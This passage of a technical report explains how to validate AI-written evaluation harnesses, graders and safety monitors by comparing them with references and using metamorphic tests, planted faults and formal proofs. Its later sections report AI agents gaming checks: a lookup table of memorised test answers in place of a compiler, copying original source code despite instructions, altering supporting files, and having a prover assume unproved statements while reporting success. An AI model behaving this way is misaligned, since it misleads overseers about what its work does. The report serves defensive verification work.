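| Flags too much | 10 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 99% |

The developer should therefore compare the harmful and harmless transcripts separately. The 990 harmless transcripts give a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the candidate flags none of them, that rate is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate of the miss rate is much less precise because there are only ten harmful transcripts. A candidate that catches all ten could still miss up to 26 per cent of harmful transcripts, at the same confidence level.

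If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of catching all of *n* independent positives is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, this probability must be no more than 0.05 when *m* is 0.05:

0.95*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59. If the candidate misses one transcript, the developer needs 93 positives for the same conclusion. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 positives with no misses.

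If 1 per cent of transcripts are harmful, finding 59 harmful ones means examining about 5,900. Collecting or writing harmful examples is faster, but the result then applies only to the kinds of harm in those examples. The examples must also be reasonably independent, because testing the monitor on 59 rewordings of one attack gives little evidence of how it handles another.

Many monitors calculate a risk score and flag a transcript if the score exceeds a threshold. For these monitors, the developer should compare the scores as well as the flags. A candidate whose scores are all slightly too low may produce the right flags on a small test and then miss borderline cases later.

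A real reference will also make mistakes, so someone should read the transcripts where the two monitors disagree, along with a random sample of those that neither flagged. Without that sample, nobody would find harmful behaviour that both monitors missed.

### Coding agents that write tests from specifications

The most direct evidence on AI-written checking tools comes from *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how coding agents write *validation harnesses*, code that checks whether ordinary software meets a specification. Any conclusion about harnesses for evaluating AI models is still an inference, but the task is similar because the agent reads a requirement and writes code that decides whether something satisfies it.

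The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 real software projects. In each task, the agent gets one requirement in plain language, the project's code and a reference implementation. The agent writes *checks*, which decide whether a program meets the requirement, and *scenarios*, which supply the inputs. Zhong and colleagues run the checks on several versions of the program. One is known to be correct, one breaks the requirement, and at least one more differs from the reference in code the requirement does not govern. A good harness rejects only the version that breaks the requirement.

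Claude Opus 5 made the faulty versions by splitting each project's specification into single requirements and writing code that broke one of them. Zhong and colleagues kept a version only if it passed the project's existing tests, its behaviour visibly differed, and a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, judged that it broke only that requirement. In a sample of 50 tasks, human reviewers confirmed 98 per cent of these decisions.

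| Agent | Rejected the faulty version | Rejected an acceptable version | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

*Share of the 291 tasks, from Zhong and colleagues.*

No agent judged every version correctly on more than 63 per cent of tasks. False alarms, where the checks rejected an acceptable version, made up 42 to 60 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. Ranking the agents only by how many faulty versions their checks caught would have put GPT-5.6-sol well above GLM-5.3, although the two were about equally reliable overall.

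Most of the missed faults were due to weak checks rather than poor scenarios. Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the fault and ran the same checks again. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the missed faults still went undetected.

The false alarms suggest that the agents had fitted their checks to the reference implementation. To test this, Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the faulty version as the reference. They told the agents to follow the specification but did not say whether the reference satisfied it. The share of tasks judged entirely correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 5 from 52 to 21 per cent. The harnesses rejected the correct program on 12 to 41 per cent of tasks, compared with 0 to 15 per cent before.

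These rates probably overstate how often such harnesses would miss ordinary bugs, because every faulty version had already passed the project's own tests. They may understate false alarms, since each harness was tested on only a few acceptable programs. For docking, the results are another reason to hide the reference from an AI writing a grader or monitor.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in an established benchmark. One programming task's tests required exact labels and log messages that were not in the instructions, so a correct solution would fail. A developer can look for this fault by docking two graders on correct answers that look very different from the official one.

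### When there is no reference

A new safety tool often has no reference implementation, so the developer has to build one or find another source of known answers.

The most direct approach is to write a second version that is slow and simple. Production harnesses often handle many tasks at once, save intermediate results and retry failed requests, all of which can introduce bugs. A reference can process one task at a time and leave out anything the specification does not require. It only needs to run often enough for the comparison. As with any second implementation, its author should not see the candidate.

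Karten and colleagues built a reference of this kind for their card game, which had no existing training environment. They extracted the rules from official websites, wrote a Python version and had the agent translate it into a faster one, which they compared with the Python. An early attempt used rules from a different card game, but component tests and checks against the rules exposed the mistake. However, the translation could have inherited any errors in the Python version's rules.

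*Hand-labelled cases* can reveal misreadings that both versions share. Verma advises testing an answer parser on labelled responses that include units, intermediate numbers, several marked answers and broken formatting. By the same calculation as for monitors, if a parser gets all 59 randomly chosen cases right, its error rate on similar responses is below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Cases that the developer picks for their difficulty are good for finding bugs but do not give an error rate.

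The labels also need checking. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong official answers in the benchmarks by finding questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check of 998 of these questions, using web searches, confirmed 238 errors but rejected 653 suspected errors. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically. For a safety monitor, two people could label each transcript independently and then discuss their disagreements.

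The developer can also plant cases with known answers and run them through the whole tool. Oracle solutions are one example, but a tool also needs cases that should fail. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a well-known benchmark for AI agents counted empty responses as successes, a fault that no number of correct solutions would reveal. These invented examples show what a developer might plant:

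| Tool | Should pass, or go unflagged | Should fail, or raise a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The official solution to every task | An empty response to every task |
| Grader | A correct answer in an unusual format | A wrong answer that mentions the correct one |
| Monitor | A harmless discussion of a dangerous subject | A harmful action near the end of a long transcript |

For a monitor, the developer should insert the planted positives where real transcripts enter and confirm that an alert reaches the person meant to receive it. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal a bug that drops the end of long transcripts before they are classified.

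*AutoEnv* (2025) describes other checks for environments that AI agents generate from a theme, with no original to copy. A separate validator tests basic properties, such as whether a player can reach the goal. Two agents that use different language models then try each environment, to check that the rewards depend on skill rather than chance. A developer could similarly test a new harness by running a strong model and a much weaker one on it. If the weaker model scores higher, the harness is worth inspecting, but the expected ranking would not show that individual scores are right.

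## How unfaithful code can match the reference, and what exposes it

A candidate can violate its specification and still match a correct reference. A fault may occur too rarely to appear in the comparison, have effects that cancel out, or affect an output that nobody compares. The author may also have fitted the code to the reference instead of the specification. These problems need different checks from the shared misreadings and faulty references described earlier.

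### Faults that rarely act

Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of a candidate's runs. The probability that 30 runs include no affected run is

0.99³⁰ = 0.74

so about three times in four, the fault leaves no trace in the data. Even when one of the 30 runs is wrong, it may look like an ordinary outlier. If the fault raises the result by 5 standard deviations (SDs) in 1 per cent of runs, it raises the average by only 0.05 SDs. A difference test would need more than 6,000 runs of each program for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. Programs that should match exactly are easier to check, because one wrong run is enough, and about 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

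Random test inputs have the same weakness. The 48 AI-written missile programs that Ron and colleagues tested all passed 200 random tests and then failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests with probability

(1 − 0.000387)²⁰⁰ = 0.93

A tester would need to run about 7,700 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the program fail at least once. Even the worst program, with 10,469 failures, had a 12 per cent chance of passing.

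Tests written by experts can miss rare faults too. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a collection of 1,046 faulty programs from a programming-contest website. All of them passed the site's standard tests, and their faults were found only when other users designed inputs to break them. The collection includes only programs that someone broke, so it doesn't show how often the standard tests miss faults, but it shows how much targeted inputs can add to those tests.

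A developer can therefore write tests that trigger the rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. One missile program measured the distance from a point to a line segment, although the specification asked for the distance to the infinite line through the segment's ends. For a segment from (0, 0) to (10, 0), the two distances are equal for any point directly above or below the segment, but for the point (15, 1), the distance to the line is 1 and the distance to the segment is 5.1. Other programs did not check whether a condition applied to the input. In both cases, a tester who wrote an input for each side of every rule in the specification would probably have found the fault with a few dozen tests.

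The easiest way to force rare cases in an evaluation harness is to replace the AI model with a short script that returns whatever the tester chooses, such as an empty response, a refusal, an error or a tie between two answers. The script can also simulate a timeout. The tester then compares how the AI-written harness and the reference handle each case.

A *coverage tool*, which records the lines of code that ran, can show which cases are still missing, but full coverage is hard to reach. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write tests for existing programs, measure the coverage and keep adding tests for lines the tests had missed. The tests covered 82 per cent of the lines in jq, a small data-processing tool, and 62 per cent in the interpreter for the PHP language.

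Coverage also doesn't measure whether a line gave the right answer. In the missile programs, the faulty circle calculation could run on many inputs and give the wrong answer only for long, flat triangles, so the tester still has to vary the inputs that reach each line.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a safety monitor should add up the risk scores of all the messages in a transcript and flag any total above 10. The candidate counts every message twice. Its author notices that it flags too many transcripts and raises the threshold to 20. The candidate now flags exactly the same transcripts as the reference, so comparing their flags on more transcripts will never reveal a difference.

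The two errors stop cancelling when someone changes one of them. If the developer later lowers the threshold to 8, as the specification describes, to make the monitor stricter, the candidate will flag every transcript whose true total is above 4. Comparing the totals as well as the flags would have exposed the double counting on the first transcript. This is another reason to dock programs one component at a time, as the team that rebuilt the HIV simulation did.

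*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful analogy, although it did not compare two programs written from one specification. The study repeated a human cooperation experiment, using language models in place of the people. Each participant has a place in a network and chooses in every round whether to cooperate with all of their neighbours or with none. If two neighbours both cooperate, each earns 7 points. If only one cooperates, that one earns nothing and the other earns 10. If neither cooperates, neither earns anything.

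The researchers tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4, whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level. As in the human experiment, cooperation among its agents fell at first and then levelled off. But individual agents behaved much more alike than the people had.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
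| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Regular grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

*Average share of rounds in which a participant cooperated, with the standard deviation between participants in brackets, from Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues.*

The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers calculated how likely participants were to cooperate, given their own last choice and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the likelihood of cooperating again after cooperating differed between agents and people by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people.

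When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, the 39-point gap shrank to 25, and in most settings the spread between individuals came closer to the human one. But the agents still followed the wrong rules. A developer who adjusts a candidate until its totals match can likewise end up with code that follows the wrong rules.

Average cooperation in this study differed by 4 to 9 percentage points, so a strict test of the averages would probably have rejected the match, but someone who looked only at the shape of the curve would have accepted it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching totals may be enough to forecast a total under similar conditions, but not to predict how individuals would respond to a change. Similarly, two simulations with different rules might agree under the settings a researcher compared but diverge under a new policy.

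### Outputs that nobody compares

A fault can also affect behaviour that the comparison doesn't cover. The AI-written C compiler that Carlini checked against GCC on the Linux kernel also passed a large set of standard compiler tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) later ran it on 299 new tests. It failed about 50, almost always because it accepted programs that were not valid C. For example, it compiled a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and a `break` statement outside any loop.

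The standard tests and the Linux kernel contain only valid code, so neither could show how the compiler handled invalid programs. The compiler passed more than 97 per cent of the new tests that used valid programs combining several language features.

The opposite gap can also occur. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task in which an agent had to add a cache, a store for recently used data. The tests covered only what happened when the cache failed, so a version that never saved anything and always reported finding nothing would have passed.

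Before docking, it helps to list every output the specification requires, including error messages, warnings and refusals to run, and to mark which ones the comparison covers. For an evaluation harness, the list might include the log of failed requests and the count of skipped tasks, which people rarely check when the score seems plausible.

### Invariants and metamorphic tests

Some checks do not need a reference, so they can reveal errors that both programs share. One such check tests an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every run. In a predator-prey simulation, the change in the number of prey at each step must equal births minus deaths. In a harness, the numbers of passed, failed and unreadable responses must add up to the number of tasks. This check would have exposed the harness that gave Gemma-4 a score of 100 per cent after dropping 998 unreadable answers.

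A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, a tester can check that a program gives the same square for a long number and its negative without knowing what that square is.

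That test alone is weak, because a program that returned 7 for every number would pass it. The tester also needs input changes that must alter the output. For example, doubling a number must quadruple its square.

Here are some invented examples for the programs in this report:

| Program | Change to the input | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation whose rules treat all directions alike | Turn the starting grid by 90 degrees | The distribution of results stays the same |
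| Harness with recorded responses | Put the tasks in a different order | Every verdict stays the same |
| Harness with recorded responses | Replace one correct answer with a wrong one | The number of passes falls by exactly one |
| Grader | Add a blank line after the answer | The verdict stays the same |
| Monitor that adds up risk scores | Add a message with a risk score of 0.3 | The total rises by exactly 0.3 |

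The last test would expose the monitor that counted messages twice, since its total would rise by 0.6.

The tester must be sure that the required result follows from the specification. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies the method's usual weakness as people guessing the relationships they test. The study avoids this problem by working on optimisation, where many relationships can be proved. For example, adding a restriction to a delivery problem can never make the cheapest plan cheaper.

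Graders that use a language model are harder to test this way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling should leave the label unchanged. But few synonyms are exact, and a model may answer differently when given the same text again. A tester should therefore compare how often verdicts change after the rewording with how often they change when the grader runs again on the same text.

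### Code fitted to the tests

A coding agent that can run tests while it works will usually keep changing its code until they pass, but the passing code may not follow the specification. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, describes code that checks for the names, sample inputs or expected text of tests the agent has seen, and treats those cases specially.

Zhao and colleagues measured how far agents' results on visible tests overstated the quality of their programs. They set 30 tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, which checked individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely.

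In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers instead of compiling anything. The lookup program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup program.

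Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts failed when a test combined them. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call every such gap "reward hacking", although they say the database agent was not cheating on purpose. The cause makes little difference for docking, because both programs would match a reference on simple settings and fail on realistic ones.

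Giving the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The main agents used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the gaps may differ in size for current models.

### Copies of the reference

Yang and colleagues set agents a task very close to docking. They gave them 200 existing programs that they could run but not read, along with user documentation, and asked for new code with the same behaviour. Hidden tests then compared the new code with the original programs.

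In a separate trial, the researchers gave the agents internet access, which they normally lacked, but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges checked each attempt, and a majority found cheating in 36 per cent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these agents had looked up the original source code. GPT-5 mini cheated on only 1 per cent of tasks. These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57 per cent of tasks for the three models that cheated most.

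*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) classifies the cheating on tasks from the same benchmark. Some submissions passed their input to the original program and returned its answer. In others, the model seemed to have reproduced the original's source code from memory, including the file names, without internet access.

These types of matching code need different checks:

| How the candidate matches | What exposes it |
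|---|---|
| It stores the results for known settings | Settings that its author has never seen |
| It passes its input to the reference | Running it on a machine without the reference |
| It reproduces the reference's code | Changing a rule in both the specification and the reference |

Testing on unseen settings does not reveal that a program copies the reference, because a copy behaves like the reference everywhere. The copy may be faithful, but it would also reproduce any bug in the reference, so the match adds no evidence that either program follows the specification.

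Changing a rule is a simple way to check for memorised code, although none of these studies tried it. For the published predator-prey model, a researcher could add a rule that food grows back only when no animal is in the cell, change the reference to match, and ask for a new candidate. If the candidate ignores the new rule, the AI that wrote it was probably relying on memory. A candidate that follows the new rule may still have taken the rest from memory, so it is best to change several rules in different parts of the program.

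Requiring another programming language makes direct copying harder. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the two strongest Claude models scored lower under this requirement, which is consistent with some reliance on memory, but all three GPT models scored higher. Comparing the text of the two programs can also miss copying, because an agent that can see the original can rewrite it thoroughly. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) addresses this problem.

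### Isolation and reading the code

Preventing a candidate's author from reaching the reference is safer than trying to detect copying afterwards. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 programming tasks that it appeared to have solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

Instructing an agent not to cheat is a much weaker safeguard than blocking its access to a file, because the agent may forget or ignore the instructions. During long tasks, an agent's record of its work becomes too long for the model to process, so the agent writes a summary and continues from that. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the instructions included three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one of the three on average, and the tenth left out about two. However, the cheating in these runs began before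 the first summary, so forgotten rules did not start it.

The final comparison should also run on a clean machine that receives only the candidate's code. Dan and colleagues found that some agents had changed supporting files outside the code they submitted. Those submissions passed in the environment where the agents had worked but failed in a fresh copy of it.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, limits what an agent can learn from its own tests. The agent can ask for a score while it works but never sees the output behind it. The final test uses inputs generated from a different, secret random seed. A docking team could tell a coding agent only whether a component matches the reference, although this makes honest mistakes harder to fix. Withholding the details only for the hidden settings is a reasonable compromise.

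Someone should also read the code, because a table of 2,900 stored answers is obvious to anyone who opens the file, however well the program performs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) gives its AI reviewer a list of warning signs that would also suit docking, including hard-coded inputs, outputs or random seeds, changes to the tests, and results that depend on the clock or on leftover files.

Automatic checks can reduce how much code people have to read. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, they flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for manual inspection. For specialised code, a program can sometimes recover the meaning of the code, as the verifier that reconstructs equations from physics input files does.

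Dan and colleagues also cite studies in which models concealed their tampering during training, so matching outputs cannot rule out a fault that the code's author is trying to hide.

### Measuring the check with planted faults

Planting errors in copies of the reference helps with choosing measures, and it can also show how many faults docking would catch. Software engineers call this *mutation testing*, and they call the altered programs *mutants*. For docking, the procedure could be:

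1. Make copies of the reference and introduce one small fault into each.
2. Remove any copy that does not run, repeats another copy or behaves exactly like the original.
3. Dock each remaining copy against the original, with the same settings, measures and number of runs as for the real candidate.
4. Divide the number of faults caught by the number of copies tested.

*STMutants* (2026) shows the method on a small scale. Language models wrote tests for 11 industrial control programs. The researchers then swapped 108 faulty versions into the same test setup and counted a fault as caught if any output differed from the expected one.

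The second step is important because some code changes don't affect behaviour. For example, Axelrod's and Axtell's code for deciding when neighbours interact looked different but was equivalent. Missing such a change is not a failure of the docking test.

Suppose docking catches 17 of 20 planted faults, or 85 per cent. With so few faults, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 64 to 95 per cent, so 85 per cent is only a rough estimate. The three missed faults are more useful because they can show the developer what to add to the test settings, such as timeouts if all three concern timeouts. Before measuring the check again, the developer should replace any faults used to improve it with new ones.

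The developer should also dock several unaltered copies, because a test that rejected every program would catch all 20 faults too. A statistical comparison may catch a fault in one set of runs and miss it in the next, so each faulty copy needs several sets of runs.

The result depends heavily on the choice of planted faults. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that planted faults are informative only if they resemble real ones. For AI-written code, good candidates are mistakes that AI systems have already made, such as treating minutes as hours, applying a doubled demand twice or counting an operator's break as work. Another possible fault is a harness that uses "greater than" where the specification has "at least".

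A check tested only on obvious faults can seem more effective than it is. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model receives a correct program and its basic tests, and must write a faulty version that still passes them. The researchers keep the versions that fail a larger, hidden set of tests. A developer could similarly ask a model for faulty versions that pass a quick docking test of ten runs, then count how many the full comparison catches.

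Planting faults cannot measure how often two authors misread a specification in the same way, because the faulty copy is designed to differ from the reference and a shared misreading produces no difference.

### Formal proof

Docking tests a program only on the inputs that someone runs, whereas a *formal proof* can cover every permitted input. The developer writes the required property in a mathematical language, and software called a prover checks that the code always satisfies it. Rare branches are then no longer a problem, as long as the property covers them. AI systems have made such proofs much easier to produce, because they can write both the code and most of the proof.

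A prover checks only the property that somebody wrote down. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

One benchmark includes 182 programs that pass the prover even though their formal specifications do not match the plain-English descriptions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives examples of AI-written specifications with the same weakness. In one task, the two numbers in a pair had to have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which would allow 3 and 6.

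Amster and colleagues' tool looks for these errors by using a model to translate the formal specification back into English. The model is not given the original requirement, so it cannot repeat it. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. The tool did better than asking one model to compare the requirement with the formal specification directly, but it still accepted almost 12 per cent of the wrong specifications written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs.

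Proof and comparison can complement each other. The Lean project (2026) describes how an AI translated the compression library zlib and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged at both steps. The translation also had to pass zlib's tests, which check behaviour the theorem doesn't cover.

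In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger had an AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the application's own code. It did crash the archive reader, which the proofs did not cover, and it found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs. This is good evidence for the proved code, though the attack looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output.

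The prover can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. One safeguard, close to docking the checkers against one another, is to run important proofs through several independently written checkers. The Lean project collects such checkers for this purpose.

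*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two approaches. AI agents wrote cryptographic and networking software, and a prover confirmed 49,280 statements about it. For most of the software, these statements ruled out crashes and similar errors but did not establish that it computed the right result.

One program set up encrypted connections using SSH, a standard for logging in to other computers. The agent had swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had written the correct formula as a property to prove. When the program was run with OpenSSH, an established implementation, the connection opened normally but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested two copies of its own program against each other, both would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated normally.

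In another program, a routine for encoding messages was correct for the smallest of several security settings and wrong for the larger ones. It passed its proofs and the published test cases for the smallest setting. Only the test cases for the larger settings exposed the error, so comparison can also miss errors if it covers too few settings.

The agents sometimes tried to get around the prover. One agent could not prove some required statements, so it had the prover assume them and reported success. A human reviewer caught this. A proof therefore needs the same kind of inspection as a docking result, especially of what it assumes and which code it leaves out.

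No one in these studies proved an evaluation harness or a safety monitor correct. Proof seems best suited to small parts with exact rules, such as the code that combines verdicts into a score. A developer could prove that every task counts exactly once and that the score never rises when a correct answer becomes wrong. It is much harder to state formally what makes an essay good or a transcript suspicious, so developers will still need to check graders and monitors that rely on a language model against known cases.
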